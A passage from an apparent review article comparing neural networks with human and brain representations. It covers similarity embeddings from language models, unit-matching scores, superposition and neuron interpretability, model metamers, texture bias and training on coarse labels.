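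The clearest matches were broad categories such as animals, food and technology. ChatGPT-3.5 had no dimensions for colour or shape but divided some categories more finely than people did, separating fruits from vegetables and hot drinks from frozen treats. Gemini had dimensions for roundness and graininess, but none for red or black.

ChatGPT-3.5's lack of colour dimensions may come from its input, because a definition of a strawberry need not mention its colour. Descriptions of the individual photographs brought the language model's choices closer to people's. But in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap across about 4,442 words, even though people had also rated words. Replacing pictures with text may matter less for people. In *Representations in vision and language converge in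 a shared, multidimensional space*, Simkova, Doerig and colleagues (2026) had 63 people judge the similarity of 100 scenes and, separately, of their captions, and found that the two sets of judgements converged.

Du and colleagues also report a strong match with brain areas that respond to bodies, places and faces. The evidence is indirect because neither model processed the photographs that volunteers viewed in the scanner. The researchers instead used CLIP, a network OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions, to estimate where those photographs would lie on each model's 66 dimensions. They then compared the estimates with scans from the Natural Scenes Dataset.

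When fitted to single voxels, ChatGPT-3.5's dimensions did about 90% as well as the human ones, and Gemini's did almost as well as the human ones. This is weak evidence, because all the estimates are weighted sums of the same CLIP features, and CLIP is a good predictor of visual cortex. The models differed more when distances were compared, where ChatGPT-3.5 reached about 60% of the human score and Gemini about 85%. But in the areas for bodies, places and faces, the human and Gemini dimensions did better than an embedding fitted to CLIP itself, so CLIP cannot account for the whole match.

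### Newer models

Both commercial models date from 2023. In *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, E, Du and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 453,642 THINGS triplets, but scored the models' choices instead of recovering new dimensions. Three sizes of Qwen3-VL, an Alibaba model that accepts pictures, agreed with people on 37–41% of triplets when they had to answer immediately. Guessing gives 33%, and the ceiling is 68.7%. Agreement rose to 52–55% when the models reasoned step by step first, and training them on human judgements raised it to about 57%. These are fairly small open models, so the strongest models of late 2026 might do better.

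Agreement looks higher after averaging over many choices. Qwen2.5-VL, an earlier model in the series, agreed with people on 57% of single triplets when it reasoned before choosing. But its similarity table for 48 objects, built from about 91,600 triplets, correlated with the human table at 0.73. The two figures are compatible because averaging removes much of the noise in single choices.

A Qwen3-VL model's agreement with human choices fell from 53% to 49% when it was told which human dimension mattered most for each triplet. The model could presumably interpret a label such as "metallic", but the label did not lead it to compare the objects as people do.

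### Answers and activations

The largest Qwen3-VL model agreed with people on 37% of triplets when it answered immediately and 55% when it reasoned first, although its weights and the photographs were the same. An embedding fitted to its answers would therefore describe the model under one set of instructions, not a fixed arrangement of its internal states.

Researchers can directly compare an open model's answers with its internal states. Du and colleagues did this for 48 objects, building one similarity table from a model's answers and another from the angles between its activation states.

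| Model | Answers with activations | Answers with people | Activations with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (text) | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2-VL (pictures) | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

Qwen2-VL's answers resembled people's much more closely than its activations did. Part of the difference may come from the choice of layer, because the researchers took the activations from the end of the vision component, before the language component produces an answer. The model may also have learned to give human-like answers from text in which people describe how they classify things, without arranging its own internal states in the same way. Outsiders have only the answers from ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini, so they have to infer these models' internal states indirectly, as they would a person's.

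Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, started instead from the activations of VGG-16, a vision network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. They recorded activations in the layer just before the output for 24,102 photographs of the THINGS objects. For each of 20 million triplets of photographs, they calculated the dot product of each pair's activations and treated the pair with the highest value as the chosen one. They then used *VICE* (2022), a later version of the method, to fit embeddings to these simulated choices and to the human ones. VICE estimates how uncertain each value in an embedding is and uses these estimates to discard dimensions.

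This gave 70 dimensions for the network and 68 for people. Two experts, who did not know which dimensions came from the network, sorted them into visual, semantic, mixed and unclear. They agreed 82% of the time, and a third rater settled the rest. Semantic dimensions, such as food, dominated in people, while visual and mixed ones dominated in VGG-16. The same difference appeared in four other networks, including CLIP, though it was smaller there. It was largest in VGG-16's early layers.

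The overall similarity tables for the network and humans correlated at 0.55, and the best-matched single dimensions at up to 0.80. But even close matches could be misleading. Photographs with high values on the network's animal dimension included some of cages and wire mesh, while some photographs of animals had low values. The usual checks, including heat maps of the important parts of a picture and artificial pictures that maximize one dimension, had suggested that the network's dimensions were easy to interpret. The mismatches became clear only when the researchers compared the dimensions with human ones.

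Mahner and colleagues also measured which dimension mattered most for each choice, by removing dimensions one at a time. In the strawberry example, removing the food dimension lowers the chance of pairing the strawberry with the banana from 71.8% to 21.2%, while removing the redness dimension raises it to 82.6%. By this test, people and VGG-16 often made the same choice because of different dimensions, so agreement on the odd one out is weak evidence of a shared code.

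The network's dimensions may be less semantic than people's partly because the researchers obtained the two sets of choices differently. People chose after naming, remembering and deliberating, whereas the network's choices came straight from one layer. Human vision may also rely mostly on visual properties in the first moments of recognizing an object, with meaning entering later. Mahner and colleagues leave this question open. Du and colleagues found that ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini had more semantic dimensions than people, but their data came from the models' answers, not from a layer. The two results are compatible because the studies used different networks and measured them differently.

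### Learning from examples

People use their knowledge of objects for more than judging similarity, so Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks*, tested whether networks predict how people learn. In one task, 91 people delivered objects to one of two cartoon dinosaurs and found out after each delivery whether they had chosen correctly. The hidden rule depended on one dimension of the 49-dimension human embedding: how metallic, how food-related or how animal-related the object was. In a second task, 82 people chose between two pictures and earned points based on one of the same dimensions. No picture appeared twice, so people had to generalize.

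For each of 86 networks, the researchers trained a simple linear model on the activation states and correct answers from the trials so far, then used it to predict the next one. They scored how well the predictions matched people's choices, including their mistakes, with McFadden's R²:

R² = 1 − (log loss of the model) / (log loss of random guessing).

If a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to every choice a person makes between two options, its log loss is 0.51 per trial, compared with 0.69 for guessing, and its R² is 0.26.

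All but one of the networks predicted choices better than chance. Versions of CLIP were the seven best predictors in the first task and the six best in the second. In the first task, 16 networks predicted people's choices better than the 49 human dimensions did, although one of those dimensions defined the rule. This is possible because people didn't know the rule, and a network that makes similar mistakes can predict their choices better than a more accurate description of the task can.

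CLIP versions had usually trained on far more pictures than the other networks, so Demircan and colleagues separated the effect of captions from that of quantity by comparing networks with the same design and pictures but different training goals. Training networks to match pictures with captions still gave better predictions than training them to compare altered versions of the same picture. Yet the caption-trained networks were less similar to the human embedding, as measured by centered kernel alignment. Across all the vision and language networks, greater similarity tended to go with better predictions (correlation 0.67). The comparison does not completely isolate the training goal, because captions also add information that the pictures lack.

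A network's score on these tasks correlated at only 0.54–0.61 with its score on odd-one-out choices, even though both used the same pictures and the task rules came from the embedding. With similarity judgements from another dataset, the correlation was 0.35. Larger networks also predicted learning better, whereas *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2023) found that size had almost no effect on odd-one-out scores. A network can therefore share much of the structure behind people's similarity judgements and still predict poorly what they will learn from a few examples.

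### Context, people and method

Similarity depends on what someone is doing. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) traces this idea to the philosopher Nelson Goodman and the psychologist Amos Tversky, who argued in the 1970s against treating similarity as a fixed distance. In the embedding model, the third object changes which pairs compete but not how much each dimension counts. Robert Nosofsky proposed in 1986 that each context has its own weights for the dimensions. If a person choosing paint gives redness three times its usual weight, the dot product of the strawberry and the fire engine rises from 1 to 3, and the chance of pairing them rises from 20.6% to 65.7%. The standard embedding averages over the contexts that the random third objects suggested. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) instead uses separate odd-one-out answers for each aspect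 of similarity.

Mahner and colleagues asked one group to judge the object in each photograph and another to judge the whole image. The two groups agreed with each other about as much as the object group agreed with itself. This makes it less likely that the semantic dimensions came from the instruction to focus on objects, but the study didn't test whether judgements change when people have a different purpose.

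The method also pools the answers of thousands of people. If half of them always grouped by colour and half always by kind, the pooled choices would look the same as if everyone switched between the two at random. The resulting embedding would include both dimensions at moderate strength and describe nobody accurately. Researchers who compare an embedding fitted to ChatGPT-3.5's answers with the human embedding are therefore comparing one system with an average over many people.

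Pooling also affects the scores, because a model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. Suppose 60% of people choose one object, 30% another and 10% the third. Two people drawn at random agree with probability 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1², or 46%, but a model that always picks the favourite agrees with a random person 60% of the time. The ceiling also depends on whose choices the model should predict. It is about 68% for the crowd, but *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) uses 86.3%, the rate at which people repeat their own answers. A score of 60% is close to the first ceiling but well short of the second.

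The number of dimensions depends on the amount of data and the fitting method. The original method gave 49 dimensions for 1.45 million human judgements and 66 for 4.70 million, and *VICE* gives 68 for the larger set. Zheng and colleagues believe that the penalty on large values encourages similar dimensions to merge, in which case a stronger penalty would leave fewer dimensions. Whether people appear to have one dimension for animals or several may therefore depend partly on how researchers fit the data. Du and colleagues' count of shared dimensions has the same weakness, because a method that merged fruits with vegetables would change how many of a model's dimensions matched a human one.

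The method does not produce meaningful dimensions from just any data. When Du and colleagues applied it to random representations, nobody could interpret the result. The dimensions also depend on which objects people judge. *Core dimensions of human material perception* used 1.8 million judgements of 600 photographs of materials and found 36 dimensions, many of them about texture and how surfaces reflect light. The THINGS objects include many animals, foods and tools, so any system that groups them sensibly will probably have dimensions for these categories. *Dynamic representation of multidimensional object properties in the human brain* points out that the human judgements used only one photograph per object. A dimension called "red" may therefore depend on which apple the researchers chose. A match between a network and people would be stronger evidence of a shared code if it held for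 new photographs and for more than one fitting method.

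## Single units and directions that match human concepts

A network can match people on a dimension such as "animal" even if none of its units responds specifically to animals, because the dimension may be spread across thousands of units. The usual similarity scores don't show whether the match holds for single units or only for whole populations of them.

### Scores that depend on the units

RSA, CKA and Procrustes distance are unaffected by rotations, even though rotations mix the units. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) illustrates this with AlexNet, an early image-recognition network. Many of the 64 filters in its first layer detect edges at particular angles, as cells in the primary visual cortex do. A random rotation leaves hardly any edge detectors, but the two versions are equivalent under CKA and Procrustes distance.

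A matching score can detect the difference. It pairs each unit in one system with a unit in the other and averages the correlations between partners. For two systems with N units each,

matching score = max over pairings π of (1/N) Σ corr(xᵢ, y_π(i)),

where xᵢ is unit i's list of responses to all the items and π(i) is its partner in the other system. The table applies the score to the toy system of cat, dog and truck.

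| Change to the toy system | Linear CKA | Matching score |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the two units | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rotate by 45 degrees | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Multiply the second unit by 10 | 0.43 | 1.00 |

The last row shows that this score isn't simply a stricter version of CKA. Correlation ignores the scale of each unit, so stretching one unit changes the geometry but not the match. The score after rotation is still high partly because lists of only three items often correlate strongly by chance.

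Strict pairing doesn't work when the systems differ in size. Khosla and Williams therefore let units split their match among several partners:

soft matching score = max over P of Σ Pᵢⱼ corr(xᵢ, yⱼ).

Here Pᵢⱼ is the share of the total match that goes to units i and j. Every unit in a network gets the same total share, so when a network of three units is compared with one of six, each of the three must spread its share over at least two of the six. The simpler method of matching every unit to its best partner can give misleading scores. Suppose networks X and Y have three units each and nothing in common, and a network Z contains copies of all six. With best-partner matching, X and Y would each score a perfect 1 with Z despite scoring 0 with each other, whereas soft matching gives each of them 0.5 with Z.

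### Axes that networks share

To test whether networks share axes, Khosla and Williams rotated one network's states in small steps and compared them with another network's at each step. If the axes were arbitrary, rotation should make no systematic difference. The networks matched best on the original axes, and the match weakened as the rotation increased, in both early and late layers. This held for networks with different random starting weights, designs and training pictures. The networks' units were similar but far from identical, and Khosla and Williams note that most hidden units have no meaning that people can name. Two networks can therefore share a privileged axis that matches no human concept.

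The probable cause is the rule that networks apply to each unit separately. For example, a rule that replaces negative values with zero turns the state (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the state by 45 degrees first gives (1.4, 0), which the rule leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). So what the network computes depends on its axes. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) found that such rules directly produce privileged axes, and a theorem in *Contravariance Theory* derives shared axes from the demands of hard tasks.

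Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, tested whether the choice of axes affects performance. They trained 180 networks to sort photographs into ten categories while pushing one layer towards or away from the axes of a reference network. The networks pushed towards those axes classified more accurately, especially when the layer was deep. But soft matching also falls when the geometry changes, so the networks pushed away may have changed in geometry as well as in axes.

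### Axes that networks share with brains

*Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports that several brain systems have preferred axes, which are consistent between individuals and between brains and networks trained on the same kind of sensory input. Nobody had built human priorities into the networks, so preferred axes can arise without information about what faces or food mean to people. The paper also reports that these axes reduce the number of active neurons and the amount of wiring needed.

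Unit matching can also distinguish models that linear prediction can't. Khosla and Williams compared four vision networks with fMRI responses to 1,000 photographs in three streams of the human visual system. Under linear prediction, the networks ranked similarly in every stream. Under soft matching, convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across a picture, fit the ventral stream better than transformers did. The ventral stream handles object recognition, and under soft matching all four networks fit it better than the other two streams. However, a match between a unit and a voxel shows only that a patch of tissue responds like the unit on average. This requires cells with similar responses to cluster together, but no single cell has to respond like the unit.

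Even with recordings from single cells, there may be no exact counterpart. In *Model-Brain Mapping Methods*, a set of lecture slides for a Stanford course, Kazemian (2025) recommends one-to-one matching for regions such as the retina, whose parts are consistent across individuals, and gives IT as an example of a region where they aren't. Soft matching has a related weakness, because it must pair every network unit with recorded neurons even if the electrodes missed the unit's counterpart. Units that the recorded neurons cannot predict will lower the score for the same reason.

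Faces provide the clearest case of a match with single neurons. According to *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Chang and Tsao found that face-selective neurons encode identity along about 50 shared axes. Each neuron's response rises steadily as a face moves along the neuron's preferred direction. Such a direction could combine many features and have no simple name.

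Irina Higgins and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal neurons*, looked for axes that people can name. They used a β-VAE, a network that compresses each face into a short list of numbers and then redraws the face from the list. Training minimizes the redrawing error plus β times a penalty on the information in the list. A large β encourages the numbers to vary independently, so one may come to control hair length and another gender. They found single neurons in macaque inferotemporal cortex whose responses closely followed single numbers in the list, and they could reconstruct faces from the signals of a handful of cells. The result doesn't show that ordinary object-recognition networks have the same units, because the researchers chose a network designed to separate factors and tested it on faces, which a few dozen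 dimensions describe well.

For other objects, the evidence concerns directions more than units. *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe* fitted axes, each combining many of a network's features, to recordings from people. In the fusiform gyrus, part of the lower temporal lobe, 41% of the visually responsive channels on the left and 44% on the right followed such an axis. One axis ran from natural to artificial objects. Because each axis combines many features, the study matches a recording channel with a direction in the network's state space, not with a unit.

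### Superposition

Researchers who study how networks compute have long doubted that single units are the right parts to analyze. Anthropic (2023) gives the standard example of a "polysemantic" unit, one in the vision network Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to the superposition hypothesis, such units arise because networks store more features than they have units. A network can do this by giving each feature its own direction across several units, because most features are absent from any one input. When two features do occur together, they cause some interference. Researchers try to undo this mixing with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each state as a combination of a few learned features. Each learned feature has its own direction, and people can often interpret these directions more easily than the units.

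Superposition would make networks with the same features look different under unit matching. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) calculated the size of this effect in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*. If a unit in one network carries a single feature and its best match in the other network mixes n independent features equally, their correlation is 1/√n, or 0.58 for three features. The correlation is 0.5 for two units that each mix two features equally but share only one.

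They tested this on pairs of small networks trained to store 64 artificial features in 8, 16 or 32 units. Different random starting weights led the networks to mix the same features in different ways. Comparing sparse autoencoder features instead of units greatly raised the matching score for networks of 16 and 32 units, to nearly 1 for the larger pair. The score fell for networks of 8 units, which had fewer stored features in common. In the deep layers of real vision networks, using sparse autoencoder features also raised the matching scores and improved linear predictions of human fMRI responses. Two networks can therefore share features even when their units match poorly, although the small networks' task forced them into superposition, and larger networks may not rely on it as much.

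Units can also mix features even when there are enough units for every feature. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three ways this can happen. One is that the features lie at right angles to one another but don't line up with the units. The rotated toy system, for example, has two units and only two features, but each unit responds to both.

### The return to neurons

Several 2026 studies of neurons in language models challenged the view that units are too mixed to interpret. These neurons are the hidden units in the part of each layer that processes each word or word piece separately. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a description of a model's computation in terms of neurons can be as sparse as one in terms of autoencoder features. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a verb agreed with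 its subject.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. The audits count a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two poles. Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer models, and argues that researchers misread the early examples of superposition. Many neurons that seem to mix meanings grew outwards from one meaning during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters.

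Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one job. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which could be one broad job or three narrow ones. Treating positive and negative activations as separate poles also raises the figure, because a neuron that is positive for one topic and negative for another counts as two clean poles instead of one mixed neuron. Studies of the brain may need a similar distinction. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* reports that many neurons in V4 respond along an axis with a meaningful image feature at each end.

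*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from November, tested a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each word piece to a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote descriptions of neurons, and another model could use a description to tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is an easy test because a description can pass even if it is too broad, such as "American states" for a neuron that responds to Colorado. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

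The pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) replied in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that results from one model don't establish a trend. In 23 open models, inneratom-ai measured how many neurons had to stay active for each word piece to keep the rise in error at 2.9%. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. In two mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the model had already sorted similar word pieces into the same subnetwork. The reply weakens the claim that networks get simpler to read as they grow. It doesn't test whether 90% of poles have one job, because each of 286,000 neurons active at once could still have a clear meaning.

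In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, 2026), Shone and Dunlap studied what neurons do rather than what activates them. An active neuron adds a fixed list of numbers, scaled by its activation, to the state that later layers use. They estimated which words this addition makes more likely. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

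This differs from saying that 99% of neurons have one meaning. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" when the text refers to John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, or to the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron responds to unrelated topics but always promotes the same name. It also doesn't represent a particular John, since people would group the program with the Gospel author only by name.

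### What a label leaves out

People or language models usually label a neuron from the inputs that activate it most, as *NeuronScope* (2026) does when it looks for several meanings in one neuron. But strong activations can be a small part of what a neuron does. Suppose a unit has an activation of 10 for 100 photographs of dogs and 1 for 5,000 photographs of grass. Its top hundred examples all show dogs, so it gets the label "dog", although grass accounts for five sixths of its total activation. This method can also easily miss rare roles. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado that occasionally responds to tornadoes instead.

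The explanation of a neuron can also change with the dataset, as it did in earlier work cited by Shone and Dunlap. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), another reply to Goodfire, notes that one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A label that fits ordinary text may fail in those situations, where people most need it.

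Labels also come from human vocabulary, which has no word for some of the patterns that units detect. If a unit responds to fur with a certain texture near two dark spots, "dog" may fit most of its top examples. The mismatch appears only with unusual items, such as a hairless dog or a fur coat with two buttons. The cages and wire mesh on VGG-16's animal dimension were a mismatch of this kind. A labeller can also find a phrase broad enough to cover almost any set of examples, so a unit that responds to several different things can seem to represent a single concept. Testing whether a unit matches the human concept would require comparing its responses with people's judgements across many items, including weak examples and near misses.

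### What interventions add

A description of a neuron, like a successful probe, doesn't show whether the network uses the information, so Tigges and colleagues also intervened on the network. They switched a neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse, and then replaced its strong activations with values that another model had guessed from the description alone. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The description therefore captured much of what the rest of the network used, at least when the neuron was strongly active.

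In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that adding a single neuron's output could steer a model's behaviour about as well as methods trained to do so. But they usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, so a neuron can carry part of a fact even if removing it alone has no effect.

Successful steering doesn't prove that a direction stands for one concept either. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single direction that steered a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly he applied it. An experimenter who tried only one strength would have given the direction one label and missed its other effects. Hewitt also found pairs of directions that each steered towards one task on their own but towards an unrelated task when added together.

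## Experiments that change the images or the training

Most of the studies so far compared people with already trained networks on ordinary photographs or texts. Ordinary photographs are a weak test because properties such as a zebra's shape and stripes occur together in them. Researchers can make images that have one property without the other. They can also change how a network learns and measure whether its states become more like people's, which helps identify what causes the resemblance.

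### What natural photographs hide

Even the layers of one network are hard to tell apart using natural photographs. *Synthesizing images to map neural networks to the human brain* started with 16 random images and adjusted them until the network's 12 layers differed in which images they represented as similar. The correlations between the layers' similarity tables fell to around zero, far below those for natural images. A brain area that matches one layer on photographs will therefore tend to match several others, even if it has little in common with what they compute. The synthesized images still produced stable activity in much of the visual cortex, so they can help show which layer an area resembles.

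*Beyond Object-Level Alignment* (Kamitani, 2026) demonstrates a similar problem in a simulated world whose objects vary independently in horizontal position, vertical position, size, angle and colour. A simulated brain encodes all five properties. One model encodes only the two positions, and another encodes only size, angle and colour. Both models scored about 0.99 against the brain, the same as a model that encodes all five, on a measure that finds the best correlation between weighted sums of two systems' units. RSA gave the two partial models lower scores than it gave the complete one, but it couldn't show which properties each lacked.

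Kamitani instead tests whether two systems change in the same way when one property changes. Suppose two pictures differ in colour. A linear map predicts how the brain's response will change, and a second map translates that change into the model's units. If the two systems change in the same way, the result should equal the change predicted for the model directly. An error of 0 means perfect agreement and 1 means chance. The position model had errors of 0.02 for position and about 0.57 for the other properties. In fMRI data from five people and three vision networks, the difference between animate and inanimate things gave the lowest error, 0.39. However, these changes were differences between existing photographs, estimated by another network, so other properties may have changed along with animacy.

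The layer that seems to match a brain area can also depend on the images. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* found that units from two or three layers together often approximated V4 neurons best, and that these layers often differed between natural and synthetic images. Data from synthetic images can be at least as good as data from natural ones. In *A 7T fMRI dataset of synthetic images for out-of-distribution modeling of vision*, the image accounted for 36–80% of the variance in responses to single presentations, compared with 20–60% for natural photographs in the Natural Scenes Dataset.

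### Metamers

Two lights with different mixtures of wavelengths can look exactly the same colour. Vision scientists call such pairs metamers and use them to find which physical differences the eye discards. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers for networks. If a layer recorded only the average brightness of a picture, any two pictures of equal brightness would be metamers for it.

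To make a metamer, the researchers recorded a network's activations at one layer for a natural photograph. They then started with random noise and repeatedly changed its pixels to bring its activations at that layer closer to the photograph's, keeping the network's weights fixed. Once the activations matched at that layer, they also matched at every later layer, so the network put the altered noise in the same category as the photograph. The researchers kept only metamers that the network categorized this way and whose activations matched the photograph's far better than those of random pairs of natural images match each other.

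People then saw the metamers and chose one of 16 categories for each. If a network discards only what human recognition discards, people should recognize its metamers. They recognized metamers from early layers, but did little better than guessing (6%) on metamers from the last layers, many of which looked like noise. This held for all ten standard vision networks tested, including three that were then among the four best on a benchmark for predicting neural responses. Two networks trained to recognize spoken words failed in the same way, and their late-layer metamers sounded like noise.

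Feather and colleagues tried several changes to find the cause.

| Change | Effect on how well people recognized late-layer metamers |
|---|---|
| Training without category labels | Still close to chance at the final layers |
| Training on pictures with altered textures, to encourage reliance on shape | No detectable improvement |
| Adversarial training | Clear improvement, but still worse than for natural pictures |
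| Training with random changes of the same size | No comparable improvement |
| Favouring smooth images when making the metamers | Some improvement, but less than from adversarial training |

Adversarial training makes networks harder to fool, but this robustness doesn't seem to explain why people can recognize their metamers. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, robustness was not significantly correlated with how recognizable the metamers were. Two modified versions of AlexNet were also equally hard to fool, yet people recognized one network's metamers much better than the other's.

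When other networks could recognize a network's metamers, people usually could too. The metamers that people couldn't recognize therefore seem to reflect quirks of individual networks that the task doesn't require. This limits the evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, because networks that group natural photographs in similar ways can still differ in which other images they treat as the same.

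A network can pass the metamer test without resembling people. A network that discarded nothing would pass, because its only metamer for a photograph would be the photograph itself, which people would recognize easily. The test detects differences that people use and the network ignores, whereas reverse predictivity detects distinctions that the network makes and the recorded neurons don't. *MAME* proposes using people's responses to guide the search for metamers, which could help map what human vision discards.

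### Images on which models disagree

Two networks may classify ordinary pictures almost equally well, so human answers to those pictures can't show which network is the better model of people. In 2020 Tal Golan, Prashant Raju and Nikolaus Kriegeskorte proposed testing networks on "controversial stimuli", images synthesized so that the networks confidently classify them differently. If one network classifies an image as a 3 and the other as a 7, at least one of them must differ from a person's answer.

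Golan and colleagues tested networks that recognize handwritten digits, using images on which the networks disagreed. The network that best matched people's answers had learned how each digit tends to look, rather than only how to tell the digits apart. In 2023 Golan and other colleagues used the same approach for language, with pairs of sentences for which two language models disagreed about which was more probable. GPT-2 predicted people's choices best, but every model they tested made systematic errors. This method ranks a given set of models efficiently, but it tests only their answers, so the best model may still reach them through internal states unlike a person's.

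Illusions are also useful because what people see in them differs from the actual picture in known ways. In 2018 Eiji Watanabe and colleagues reported that a network trained to predict the next frame of a video, but not trained on illusions, predicted rotation in a still picture that people see as rotating. But Kirubeswaran and Storrs later found that such networks reproduce the effect inconsistently, so a few shared illusions are weak evidence of a shared mechanism.

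### Texture and form

The same sixteen square patches can form a picture of a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. A person sees two different animals, but a system that only registers which local patterns are present cannot tell the pictures apart. Many networks rely on texture more than people do when they classify objects, so their success at predicting brain activity could come from texture alone.

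Loke, Soerensen and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Networks Are Predictive of Neural Data Through Textures*, tested this with electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity from the scalp. They scrambled 200 photographs so that the textures remained but no object was recognizable, and recorded EEG from 57 people who saw both versions. Five networks predicted people's responses to the original photographs only marginally better when given the originals than when given the scrambled versions.

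But this design favours texture. A new picture appeared every 200 milliseconds, which left little time for the later responses that seem to matter for difficult objects. Loke and colleagues also used a vision network to extract the textures, so the scrambled images preserved the kind of information that such networks measure. A different technique might have preserved less of it.

*Shared texture-like representations, not global form, underlie deep neural network alignment* (2026) also attributes the match between networks and human vision to texture. If this is right, it would help explain why networks that recognize objects more accurately don't reliably predict neurons' responses better, since the added accuracy may depend on something other than texture. *Texture bias in primate ventral visual cortex* used objects whose shape, texture and pose varied independently and reports a texture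 bias in macaque IT, so the brain itself may emphasize texture at this stage. A network could then match IT well and still differ from people's judgements, which depend more on shape.

Two results count against texture as a complete explanation. Training on pictures with altered textures did not make metamers more recognizable, so networks and people must also differ in other ways. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* found that networks with better Brain-Score results don't represent textures more as humans do. A shared reliance on texture may let networks predict much of the brain's response without perceiving texture as people do.

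### Coarser labels

Vision networks usually learn to sort the more than one million photographs in ImageNet into 1,000 categories, many of them individual breeds and species. In *An extremely coarse feedback signal is sufficient for learning human-aligned visual representations*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) tested whether networks need such fine distinctions to become human-like. They trained networks on the same photographs grouped into 2 to 64 categories, then compared them with networks trained on all 1,000.

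The researchers made the categories by passing the pictures through an existing network, such as CLIP or AlexNet, and finding the directions in which its states varied most. They split the pictures at the median along the first direction to get two categories, split them again along the second to get four, and so on. In CLIP, the first direction separated natural objects from manufactured ones, and the second separated big cats from fruit on branches. They then trained new networks from scratch on these categories.

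The networks were compared with the similarity structure recovered from people's odd-one-out judgements. An AlexNet-like network trained on eight CLIP-derived categories scored 0.58 on RSA, compared with 0.39 for the same design trained on 1,000 categories, and it was closer to people for 82% of the objects. Even two categories gave a large improvement, and scores levelled off after about eight. The best of these networks also scored higher than every ready-made network in the comparison, including CLIP itself. Coarse labels also helped in three newer designs. A network trained on coarse labels with only 10,000 pictures scored higher than the 1,000-category network, which was trained on about a hundred times as many pictures.

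Similarity to the brain rose less. Networks trained with eight categories were as similar to macaque IT and the human ventral stream as the network trained with 1,000. When Mehta and Bonner fitted encoding models to the human data instead, the networks needed 32 categories to match it. Two categories were enough in the primary visual cortex of macaques, but this is weak evidence about labels because an untrained network did best there.

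Several controls help to identify the cause:

- Categories based on raw pixels, which mostly captured brightness and simple layout, produced much less similarity to the brain. Coarseness alone is therefore not enough.
- Categories from WordNet, a dictionary-like hierarchy of nouns, also worked, but less efficiently. They gave better results than the 1,000 categories from 10 categories upwards for human judgements, and at 57 for the ventral stream.
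- Reducing the 1,000-category network to its few strongest directions did not reproduce the improvement, so coarse training reorganizes the states instead of just removing detail.

The coarse labels may still contain human knowledge. Three binary splits give at most three bits per picture, but where the splits fall depends on what the source network learned, and CLIP learned from captions that people wrote. Categories from DINOv3 are a better test because it trained on pictures without labels or captions. Networks trained on eight or more of these categories were more human-like than the 1,000-category network, but those trained on two or four were not.

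The measure also gives more weight to differences between broad groups than to differences within them. Among 1,854 varied objects, most pairs are quite different, such as a dog and a truck, and few are as similar as two breeds of dog. A network can therefore score well by cleanly separating animals, food and vehicles, even if it doesn't arrange the members of each group as a person would. Mehta and Bonner acknowledge that people must learn more than a handful of broad distinctions to recognize particular things.

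### Learning to learn

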